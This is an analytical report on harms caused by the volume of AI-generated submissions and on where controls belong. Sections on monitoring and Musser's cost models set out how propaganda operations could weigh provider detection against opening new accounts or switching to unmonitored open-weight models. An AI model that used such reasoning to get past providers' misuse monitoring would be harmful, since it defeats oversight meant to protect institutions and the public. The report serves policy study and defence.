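# Where to control harms from the volume of AI output: model providers, receiving institutions or the law

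## What volume harms are and who can see them

A volume harm comes from the number of items an institution receives, such as messages, papers, bug reports or legal filings. It can occur even when each item is acceptable by itself. Generative AI makes such harm easier to cause because a person can now produce a text in minutes that takes someone else much longer to judge. Limits on volume could apply at the company that runs the model, on the network that carries the text, at the institution that receives it, or afterwards in court.

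An early case was *Clarkesworld*, an online science fiction and fantasy magazine that pays about 12 cents a word and takes stories from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said in Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci-fi?* (2023) that the staff noticed about 50 apparently AI-written stories in December 2022, twice as many in January, and more than 500 in February by the 20th. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) reported that 38% of February's submissions so far were spam that had led to bans. On 20 February, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke closed the portal. The magazine had by then received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

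None of the 500 stories had a chance of publication. Clarke told Marketplace that they were among the worst the magazine had received in 17 years. Reading them took up the editors' time, so human authors whose stories were in the same pile had to wait.

*AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), opens with *Clarkesworld* as an example of a wider pattern. Schneier and Sanders argue that the difficulty of writing and thinking used to limit what people sent to many institutions, so the institutions never had to. Without that difficulty, they argue, the people at the receiving end cannot keep up. Their examples include newspapers' letters pages, legislators' offices, courts, conferences, open-source software and hiring.

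*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that a coherent manuscript used to be a weak sign that its author had worked on it and had chosen it over others. The paper also shows that if each author submits k times as many manuscripts and total reviewer time stays fixed, the time available for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. Naito (2026) adds in *Flow-by-Flow* that where anyone may submit, nothing ties the number of submissions to what reviewers can check.

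### One sender, many senders, good items

Sometimes one sender produces very many items. Courts had this problem long before AI with "vexatious litigants", who file one meritless claim after another. They have a right to file each claim, but together the claims overwhelm the court.

Sometimes the volume comes from many senders who each produce a few items, as it mostly did at *Clarkesworld*. As far as Clarke could tell, the stories came from people following "side hustle" blogs and videos, which explained how to make money with ChatGPT and listed magazines to try.

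Volume can also cause harm when the items are good. If an AI tool tells people about a benefit they are entitled to and fills in the form correctly, the agency may get more valid claims than its staff can process. The claims may come from one firm acting for thousands of clients or from thousands of people applying themselves. Removing bad claims would help little because there are few of them.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), the best collection of cases so far, describes 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to the public's use of AI. Most involved ordinary users acting in good faith, which suggests that good faith is the norm. Some involved individuals cheating for personal gain, and a few were organised campaigns, such as those to challenge entries on voter rolls. The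 collection cannot show how much of each surge AI caused, and demand for some of the services was already rising before ChatGPT existed. It also leaves out any surge that nobody publicly blamed on AI.

Schmitz and colleagues distinguish between a rise in the number of requests and a rise in their complexity. They found a rise in number in 50 of the 84 cases, a rise in complexity in 76, and both in 42. Only a rise in number counts as a volume harm in this report, but longer items also take up review capacity, and limiting the number of items does not make them shorter.

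Schneier and Sanders welcome AI that helps a citizen put an experience into words for a legislator, since the rich could always hire writers, and they object to a lobbyist using it to pass off one opinion as many. This moral distinction matters a great deal for deciding what to forbid, but the clerk who handles the inbox has to spend time reading both kinds of letter.

### From the model to the reader

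Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to write a letter urging the council to keep a library open. The company that runs the model, the model provider, can record the account, the time, the prompt and the answer. It does not normally learn whether the resident sent the letter, rewrote it, threw it away or sent it forty times. Even the fraud investigations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, and OpenAI could not verify how much money they had taken.

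Often the provider knows less than that, because its customer may be another business that has built a letter-writing app on top of the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that such businesses attach an identifier for each user, so thousands of people may appear to OpenAI as a single customer. Some business customers also have an arrangement that OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, OpenAI's existing safeguards check requests one at a time, and the company has previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests.

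The resident then sends the letter through a carrier, here an email host. The host can count how many messages each customer sends and see which addresses they go to, but it has no record of how anyone wrote them. The letter then reaches the council, which is the receiving institution, or receiver. The council has the text of each letter, the name on it and the full count of letters about the library. It does not know which tool produced any of them, or whether two names belong to different people.

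| Party | What it can count | What it usually cannot tell | Controls it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and text per account on its own service | Whether the user sent the text, where, and what users of other services sent | Rate limits, volume pricing, proof of personhood, adding provenance signals |
| Sender | Their own items | How many other people are writing | Restraint, perhaps under threat of liability |
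| Carrier | Messages per customer on its own network | Which tool wrote them; traffic on other networks | Limits or charges on sending, filtering, proof of personhood |
| Receiver | Everything that arrives | Which tool wrote it; how many people stand behind the names | Caps, volume pricing, filters, proof of personhood, reading provenance signals |

The controls in the last column work as follows.

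- A rate limit restricts how much one account may generate at a model provider in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits on requests and on tokens (word fragments) per minute. Anthropic sets them for each customer organisation, to mitigate misuse and to manage capacity.
- Volume pricing is a charge that rises with each item. A provider can charge for generating it, a carrier for sending it or a receiver for accepting it.
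- Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to one distinct human, ideally without revealing who. It does not limit anyone's output. It stops one person from opening a thousand accounts to get round a limit that applies per account.
- A provenance signal is information attached to content or hidden in it that shows where it came from, such as a watermark or signed metadata. The provider has to put it in, and somebody further along has to look for it.
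- A recipient-side filter is a rule or classifier by which the receiver sorts or rejects what arrives. Email hosts run similar filters on their customers' behalf.
- A cap limits how many items one person may submit to a receiver in a given time. Since October 2026 the preprint repository arXiv has accepted two submissions a month from each submitter. A cap can work without judging quality, detecting AI or charging a fee, as *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) observes.
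- Liability makes somebody answer in law for a flood after it has happened. That could be the sender or, on some theories, the provider.

In Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), Clarke said that detectors were unreliable, that a submission fee would shut out too many real authors, and that paper submissions were not workable for the magazine. He also feared that editors would fall back on authors they already knew or block whole regions, which would hurt new and foreign writers.

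Clarke settled on a recipient-side filter. *Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023 with an automated check, which he wrote himself and whose criteria he keeps secret. It sends suspicious stories to a separate queue rather than rejecting them, and Clarke reads that queue himself while the other readers carry on with the main pile. He describes the check as a "pressure valve" and says that the magazine has since come through surges much worse than the one that closed it. The check gives him substantial extra work, and it delays misjudged stories by anything from hours to a couple of weeks.

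Clarke's later figures show that a receiver can have trouble identifying AI-assisted work even with a filter. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for the year, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. Stories he suspected of some AI assistance or translation, without being sure enough to ban the author, also rose by about 130 a month. The whole increase may therefore have come from AI-assisted work, but Clarke cannot prove it for any given story.

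### Thirty thousand letters

Whether a volume harm is visible depends on who is looking, as an invented example shows. A public office has enough staff to read 5,000 letters a month. A proposal annoys 10,000 people, and each uses AI to write three letters, all polite, relevant and sincere. The office receives 30,000 letters that month, so it can read only one in six or give each a sixth of the usual time.

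Suppose that five model providers share the work equally. Each has 2,000 of these people as users and writes 6,000 of the letters, three per account. Three letters a month is ordinary use of a chatbot, and the 6,000 are scattered among everything else the provider's customers asked for, so no provider has any reason to notice them. If all five pooled their records, they could in principle find the 30,000, but only if they could tell from the prompts which letters were meant for this office. The office can see the total without any effort, but it would not know which provider to contact.

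Per-person limits would not prevent the overload here, whoever sets them. If every provider allowed one such letter per user, or the office accepted one per person, 10,000 letters would still arrive, twice what the staff can read.

If a single account instead writes all 30,000 letters and signs them with 10,000 invented names, three letters to a name, the account stands out to its provider, but the other four providers have no sign of it. The office receives the same number of letters per name as before, so its staff may believe that 10,000 people have written to them, unless the wording gives the sender away. The carrier would probably notice 30,000 messages from one email address, but might not notice the same number from thousands of addresses at different hosts.

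A rate limit will not necessarily stop a conspicuous customer. On the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers, an organisation may generate 400,000 tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. If a 300-word letter takes about 400 tokens, all 30,000 letters would take about 12 million tokens, or half an hour at full speed. The job could take longer in practice, because Anthropic also limits how fast usage may grow, gives new customers lower limits at first and caps monthly spending on this tier at $500. But the limits apply to tokens and requests of every kind, and a software company may well use as many tokens for ordinary business.

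Small changes to the story can mislead the provider too. If the single sender opens 2,000 accounts at each of the five companies, every provider again sees three letters per account. If the 10,000 real people all use the same letter-writing app, and the app's maker doesn't pass on user identifiers, one provider sees 30,000 letters from one customer and may mistake the 10,000 people for one spammer.

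### Models that nobody supervises

Every letter so far has passed through a provider's machines, but a letter written with an open-weight model doesn't have to. The model's developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer or a rented server. Schneier and Sanders conclude that there is no way to turn the technology off, because highly capable models are widely available and can run on a laptop.

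A provider can count, charge for and refuse requests because they come to its own servers. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer does not receive their requests, so it has no logs to read and no accounts to suspend. It also cannot recall those copies or restrict them by releasing a new version. A licence can forbid mass mailing, but the developer would have to learn of a breach from someone else. Training a model to refuse certain requests carries over to the copies, at least until a user retrains them. However, that training responds to what a request asks for, and the weights do not record how many letters the user has already generated. Users can also remove a counter or watermark that is built into the surrounding software.

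Users can therefore respond to a control by switching to another provider or to an open-weight model. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked it to edit reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider operation ran models on its own machines. In that case the apparent switch followed a refusal over content, and a limit on quantity might drive away fewer users or more.

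Companies also host open-weight models for paying customers. Like other model providers, these companies can set rate limits, but their customers can take the same model elsewhere. A sender can also avoid hosts by running the model on a laptop, which is slower. At an assumed 20 tokens a second, one laptop writing one letter at a time would need about a week to produce the 30,000 letters. None of the five providers would have a record of the letters, and the office would still receive all 30,000.

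## Arguments and cost models for control by model providers

A provider can train its model to refuse certain requests. It can also monitor accounts and restrict those that misuse its service. Writers on the subject often discuss only one of these methods, and most have had in mind fraud or propaganda, where somebody intends harm.

### Why a model cannot tell marketing from phishing

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on the model for safety. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at the attached file. An honest colleague could write the same thing, and marketing emails are similar. The harmful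 part is the attachment or web page, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model.

The model therefore lacks the one fact that separates the fraud from the ordinary email. It must either refuse to write emails in general or write some for criminals. Better training would not solve this, because the missing fact is not in the request. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

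Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where people use the output. Email scanners and lists of known bad web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They do not call refusals useless, and they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that a developer may reasonably refuse to make any nude images. The model can't verify consent, but a ban on nudes would burden legitimate users far less than a ban on emails would.

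In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how many harms come from kinds of output that models could tolerably refuse altogether, such as nude images, rather than from kinds they could not, such as email.

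### Refusing stories, letters and claims

Volume harms are even harder for a model to recognise than phishing. A phishing scheme contains something harmful, so a model given the whole scheme could in principle recognise it. More context would not help a model with the 30,000 sincere letters, because the harm comes from their total number.

Refusals alone would keep machine-written stories away from *Clarkesworld* only if a model refused to write short stories. As a milder measure, a provider could train its model to tell users who name the magazine that its editors reject machine-written work. That would fit O'Keefe's view and might deter an honest beginner, but someone following a "side hustle" video could leave out the magazine's name.

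Refusal makes the least sense when the items are valid. A model that declined to fill in a correct benefit claim would shorten the agency's queue by denying help to a person who is entitled to the money. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy is also hard to apply here, since a scanner would find nothing wrong with valid claims. The agency needs more staff or some limit on the number of claims.

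When a single sender produces thousands of items, however, the provider may have a record of them all in one account. Narayanan and Kapoor think that finding misuse afterwards is a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries together, while the model has to judge them one by one. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight model, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument against relying on the model therefore doesn't rule out control by the provider. The analyst still has to distinguish a spammer's account from that of an app with thousands of real customers.

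*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes to supply the missing context by verifying users. Only verified users would receive answers that could serve both good and bad purposes. This could work well for a question about viruses, where it helps to know whether the user is a microbiologist. Verification helps much less with volume, because a provider that knows a user lives in the town may still not know whether the council has time to read another letter.

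Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective and that sophisticated users can avoid them by using open models. He concludes that managing misuse of open models means concentrating on its downstream effects. For volume harms, much depends on how sophisticated the users are. Ordinary users were behind most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and they may put up with a restriction that a professional spammer would quickly get around.

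Even if defences are best placed downstream, the people there shouldn't necessarily have to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but they see no legal tool to enforce this duty.

### Influence operations

Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, did not look for one best place. Their report, a joint project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, deals with covert campaigns to shape public opinion. They consider measures at four stages:

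- model construction, when a developer builds and trains the model
- model access, when people get to use it
- content dissemination, when propagandists spread what it wrote
- belief formation, when readers come to believe it.

The developer or provider controls construction and access, while platforms and carriers mostly control dissemination. The scheme needs one change for volume harms, because a large volume of output can do damage before anyone has formed a belief. For example, teaching the public to be sceptical of propaganda does not help a clerk who has 30,000 letters to open.

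### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Micah Musser, who co-wrote the report, later estimated costs at the access stage. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models a propaganda office that wants short social media posts as cheaply as possible. The office can pay people either to write the posts or to check drafts written by a language model. Because public evidence on such offices is thin, Musser used wide ranges for the inputs and drew 10,000 random combinations from them.

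| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job adverts and press reports, mostly about Russia's Internet Research Agency |
| Posts written by hand per hour | 5 to 25 | Press reports on Russian operations |
| Speed of checking a draft compared with writing a post | 2 to 10 times as fast | Studies of programmers who used AI suggestions |
| Computing cost per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | OpenAI's and Cohere's prices in 2023, with room for the higher cost of self-hosting |
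| Cost of being detected once | Half an hour's to two hours' wages | Musser's own assumption, "perhaps generously" |

A post written by hand costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts per hour, which comes to 44 cents on average. With a model, the office also pays for the drafts it throws away:

cost per usable post = (cost of checking a draft + computing cost) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

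Suppose checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a post. Each check then costs about 9 cents, and computing adds about 1 cent per draft. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs 13 cents, about 70% less than one written by a person. If only one in five is usable, it costs about 50 cents, and the office saves nothing by generating drafts.

Across all the combinations, Musser found that a model begins to save money when about 25% of its drafts are usable. The 95% range is wide, from 12% to 51%, mainly because nobody knew how fast people could check drafts. A highly reliable model cuts the cost of content by up to 70%. A campaign of ten million posts would save an expected $3 million if 75% of drafts were usable, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

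Musser then adds a provider that monitors its accounts. Each draft, usable or not, carries the same small chance of detection. When the provider detects the office, it closes the account, and a worker has to open another, which costs $6.84 on average in the worker's time. Monitoring therefore adds $6.84 multiplied by the chance of detection to the office's expected cost per draft.

A 1% chance of detection adds about 7 cents to the cost of each draft. In the example above, a usable post would cost 22 cents instead of 13, still half the price of writing it by hand. Below about 0.1%, monitoring hardly affects the office. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the provider would need a detection rate of about 4% per draft (range 0.9% to 12%) before the office went back to writing by hand. After that, better detection would add nothing to the office's costs. If the office has no other model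 to use, perfect monitoring could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign, depending on how good the model is.

Musser left out limits on volume but noted that the same method could cover them. In a rough extension of the method, limiting each account to 100 drafts before the office has to open another would affect costs about as much as a 1% chance of detection. Matching the 4% rate would require a limit of 25 drafts per account, but plenty of honest users ask a chatbot for more than 25 pieces of text. A limit that resets every month would be weaker, since the office could reuse its old accounts.

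### When the propagandist has an open model

The calculation changes when the office can also use an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. Leaving set-up costs aside, it stays with the hosted model only as long as

chance of detection × cost of a detection < cost per draft × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

Here p₁ is the share of the hosted model's drafts that are usable, and p₂ is the same share for the open model. The right-hand side is the office's gain per draft from using the hosted model. If the open model is 90% as good, that gain is only about 1 cent in the example above. If monitoring costs more than that, the office will switch to the open model, where it can carry on almost as cheaply.

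Musser estimates that a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to make the office leave the provider. Monitoring can then add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, provided that more than half of each model's drafts are usable. Raising the detection rate from 0.2% to 4% would not help the provider against this office. A limit of 500 drafts per account would have roughly the same effect as the 0.2% rate.

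Another estimate in the paper is higher, at $740,000 (range $44,000 to $3.0 million), when 70% of the open model's drafts are usable. But with average inputs, the inequality above gives only about $100,000 when 70% of the open model's drafts and 75% of the hosted model's are usable. The direction of Musser's result is more reliable than the dollar amount.

Small campaigns may still stay with the hosted model because an open one takes some setting up. In one of Musser's examples, the office can spend $600 on further training to make an open model as good as the hosted one, whose provider detects 0.1% of drafts. The $600 pays for itself after about 130,000 posts (range 38,000 to 420,000), far more than a resident with three letters to write would need.

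Musser also doubts that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because somebody had copied the output without reading it. By Musser's figures, an open model would have been cheaper even for a fairly small campaign, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Musser's cost model covers only the cost of writing. Running thousands of fake accounts may cost more than filling them with text, and monitoring by the model provider does not affect that expense.

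### The same sums in 2026

Musser's prices are out of date. GPT-4, the most expensive model in the calculation, cost $60 per million output tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models at between $4.50 and $40. The lower prices change the results very little, because wages made up most of the cost even in 2023.

The need to pay those wages has changed more. Musser assumed that a person would check every post, because 2023 models often produced unusable text. Current models can also act as agents, using other software to carry out a whole task, including sending messages. If the office stops checking, a draft costs about a cent or less, and a model can be worth its cost even when most of its drafts are poor.

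Without wages, the hosted model's advantage also shrinks. At a cent per draft, an open model that is 90% as good costs the office only about a tenth of a cent more. If a person still had to open each new account, one detection in every 6,000 drafts would be enough to make the office switch. Musser's conclusion about open alternatives is therefore stronger now than in 2023, at least for organisations that send in bulk and watch their costs.

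### How much volume a control removes

Most people who write to a council do not work out their costs like this, and some of them would give up rather than look for another model. A simple formula allows for both kinds of sender:

reduction in volume = s × e × (1 − w)

In the formula, s is the share of the volume that passes through models with the control, e is the share of that volume that the control stops, and w is the share of the stopped volume that returns because users switch.

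In an example with invented values, 80% of letters pass through controlled models, the control stops half of those, and 60% of the stopped letters come back. The reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, so the office with 30,000 letters would still receive 25,200. If the senders are casual users and only 10% of the stopped letters come back, the reduction is 36% and 19,200 letters arrive. Letters that people then write by hand would make both reductions smaller.

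The reduction can't exceed s. The office in this example can read 5,000 letters, so it needs volume to fall by 83%. A control that covers 80% of the letters can't reduce it that much, even if it stops every one of them and nobody switches.

Growth can also quickly offset a modest reduction. If volume doubles every month, a 16% cut delays the problem by about a week. Volume at *Clarkesworld* grew at least that fast.

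The share s depends on how many providers take part. If one of five equal providers acts alone, s is at most 0.2, and w will probably be high because users can easily switch to the other four. If all five act together, their users have fewer alternatives. A rule that also covered companies hosting open-weight models, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose for monitoring, would exempt only people who run a model themselves.

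Picking the best value for each letter separately would be a mistake, because a control that stops a lot of volume tends to affect the people most likely to switch. The values in this table are invented.

| Senders and control | s | e | w | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who write three letters each; limit of 100 letters a month | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Bulk sender; limit of 100 letters a month | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 7.6% |
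| Residents who write three letters each; small charge per letter | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 21.6% |

The limit doesn't affect the residents because none of them reaches it. It stops nearly everything the bulk sender tries to write, but that sender has a strong incentive to switch to another model. A small charge does affect the residents, and most of those it deters don't look for another model. However, it may deter sincere residents as easily as half-hearted ones. It would also have to apply to many other uses of the chatbot, since the provider often can't tell a letter to the council from a personal letter.

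Musser's model can't supply a realistic w for the public, because everyone in it switches as soon as that saves money. There is some evidence about heavier users. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, so its customers can switch very easily. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automated tasks, a category that includes mass letter-writing. Neither source provides much evidence about people who use a single chatbot on their phone.

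### How far behind open-weight models are

Switching is less attractive if the open model is much worse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests on a scale meant for comparisons over time, and found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

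On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Labs may have reached these scores sooner with models they had not released.

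Other estimates are somewhat larger. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with unpublished questions, possibly because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

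Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones probably makes no difference to writing a letter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models and may overstate their abilities, but a person can write a letter to the council in far less than eight hours. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked in the top ten for creative writing and came first on a benchmark of editorial writing. Even among closed models, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the most powerful is not appreciably better than the second most powerful for most everyday purposes.

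These comparisons overstate the abilities of models that people can run at home. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight specialised processors, according to Tom's Hardware, so most people who want it will have to use a hosting company, which can count their requests. On a related index, the best open model that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. The models that are hardest to supervise are therefore much more than 93 days behind.

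Even if open models lag behind, they may still be good enough to cause harm through volume. The chatbots of early 2023 were already good enough to make *Clarkesworld* close submissions. According to Musser, by March 2023 researchers had brought an open model up to the level of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for less than $600. Senders who don't care about quality have therefore hardly had to wait for open models to catch up.

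The gap matters more when the work is difficult. NIST, the US standards agency, reported on tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. A software project may therefore receive its best AI-assisted security reports from users of the leading closed models, although almost any model can produce worthless ones.

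### What a developer can leave out

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to control what people could do with the model before releasing its weights, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The new model was therefore still much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek, so users who wanted slightly more help with hacking could use that model instead.

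The cuts may have had a limited effect because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot kept the general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Developers have had better results with more self-contained knowledge. In a project called Deep Ignorance, researchers filtered stand-ins for dangerous biological information out of a model's training data, Fortune (2025) reports. The model became less able to produce that information but did just as well on most other tasks. The protection was also harder to undo than protection added by later training. Anthropic has tested a method that puts such knowledge in a separate module, which the developer can turn off.

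O'Keefe's point is strongest here because a gap in a model's knowledge, unlike a rate limit, remains in every copy that people download. But the developer has to be able to separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest. A letter to the council about a library takes the same grammar, manners and general knowledge as a letter to a landlord about a leaking roof, so a developer could not prevent one and keep the other by removing texts from the training data.

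## Formal models of caps and fees at the receiver

A receiver can limit how many items it accepts, or charge for them, without knowing which AI model wrote them, so a sender can't get past these controls by switching to an open-weight model. In 2026 several researchers built mathematical models of how well caps and fees would work. Most of these describe academic journals, but the simplest applies to any office with an inbox.

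### When load overtakes capacity

Naito starts from the condition under which people can still review everything properly:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the review capacity. If the council office from the earlier example needs ten minutes for each letter, its capacity of 5,000 letters a month equals about 833 hours of staff time, and the 30,000 letters would take 5,000 hours.

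Reviewers may start to rush when their load, V × L, exceeds C. As evidence that rushing does harm, Naito cites patent examiners, who searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones when a promotion cut their hours for each application.

Now suppose that load grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while hiring adds the same amount of capacity each year, equal to a fraction a of the original capacity. Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. Load catches up with capacity after t years, when

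(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + a × t)] ÷ ln(1 + g)

Load always exceeds capacity eventually, because compound growth overtakes linear growth. The starting capacity and the rate of hiring appear only inside logarithms, so even large increases in them delay that point only slightly. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical office that starts with twice the capacity it needs.

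| Growth in load | Measure | Years until overload |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | None | 2.6 |
| 30% a year | Add a tenth of the original staff every year | 3.9 |
| 30% a year | Add a fifth of the original staff every year | 5.5 |
| 30% a year | Double the staff once | 5.3 |
| 30% a year | Remove 95% of the load permanently | 14.1 |
| 15% a year | None | 5.0 |

Doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, the time load takes to double at 30% growth. Halving the growth rate postpones it nearly as long without any new staff. Naito concludes that receivers should try to slow the growth of what they admit to review, since hiring and one-off reductions only delay the overload. But a filter that removed 95% of the load would delay it by 11.4 years if senders didn't learn to get past it, and that is a long time for most institutions.

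Growth in volume varies by repository and field. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* counted 26.8% more submissions to arXiv in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and 33.5% more entries in its mathematics listings. At those rates, volume would double in 2.9 and 2.4 years respectively. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that economics postings on arXiv rose by about 32% in the year to June 2026. Working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which accepts them only from affiliated economists, stayed about level. That fits Naito's view that the danger comes from letting anyone submit. However, the newsletter paulgp, in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, concluded that the growth of working papers had sped up far less than talk of a deluge implies, except on the repository SSRN.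 One or two years of fast growth also don't show that growth will compound for a decade.

Naito's other main assumption is that capacity grows linearly. If capacity grew by the same percentage as load, load would never overtake it, but the number of reviewers would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. AI could also raise capacity by shortening each review. Naito replies that where a person is accountable for the decision, someone must still check the AI's work. This reply doesn't apply where a machine can settle whether an item is correct, as with a formal mathematical proof, and Naito excludes such cases.

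### Charging for length and limiting the queue

A cap limits V but not L. Naito expects people who are limited to a few patent applications to use AI to pack more claims into each one. The proposed system, Flow-by-Flow, therefore also scores each submission by the work it is likely to cause.

The receiver can score a submission without judging the quality of its content. It counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the median for the field. It then multiplies these ratios, counting any ratio below 1 as 1 so that low counts can't offset a high one. A submission with twice the median of all three features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but few claims and references scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10.

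Patent offices already charge for some of these features. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it introduced the charge for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A charge on one feature can evidently change the form of a submission without much reducing its substance, which is why Naito combines several features.

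Someone whose submission scores too high, or who has used up their allowance, can still submit but has to wait. In Naito's illustration, the person shows identification at an office and waits there for two hours times the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold would mean a sixteen-hour wait. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. A company could still hire people to wait, but it would have to pay them for every submission.

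Waiting would deter people who send thousands of items in the hope that a few succeed, but it would do little to deter valuable submissions. With a wage of 30 an hour and a score twice the threshold, a submission worth 10,000 would still justify the wait unless the basic wait exceeded 166 hours. Naito does not recommend the waiting rooms and hopes somebody will find a less burdensome method.

Flow-by-Flow also limits reviewers' total time, for example to 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order and carry the rest over to the next week. They never have to rush, whatever submitters do, but submitters may have to wait. If the load starts at 100 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, after ten years the office can admit only about 7% of it without lengthening the queue.

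When the necessary waits become unreasonable, Naito suggests allowances or lotteries. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, model a voluntary lottery that rejects some papers at random before review, so that the remaining papers get more careful reviews. In the model, authors who care enough about the quality of what their field publishes enter their weakest papers, on which they have the least to lose.

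The benefit of caps and fees depends on how much worse reviews get when reviewers are busy. In Tang and colleagues' main examples, a 10% cut in load would reduce the error in reviews by more than half. That is a strong assumption, and one experiment they cite gives a reason to doubt it. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS repeated an earlier test in which two panels judged the same papers. It received five times as many submissions as in the earlier test, and the panels disagreed no more often. However, the conference may also have found more reviewers.

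### Where the three years come from

Naito ran 100,000 simulations with different assumptions to estimate how long Flow-by-Flow would delay overload at a receiver. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year, and the review time per item by 10% to 40%. In the median simulation, a receiver that only added reviewers became overloaded in year 5, while one with a limit on submissions and the score became overloaded in year 8. The median delay was three years.

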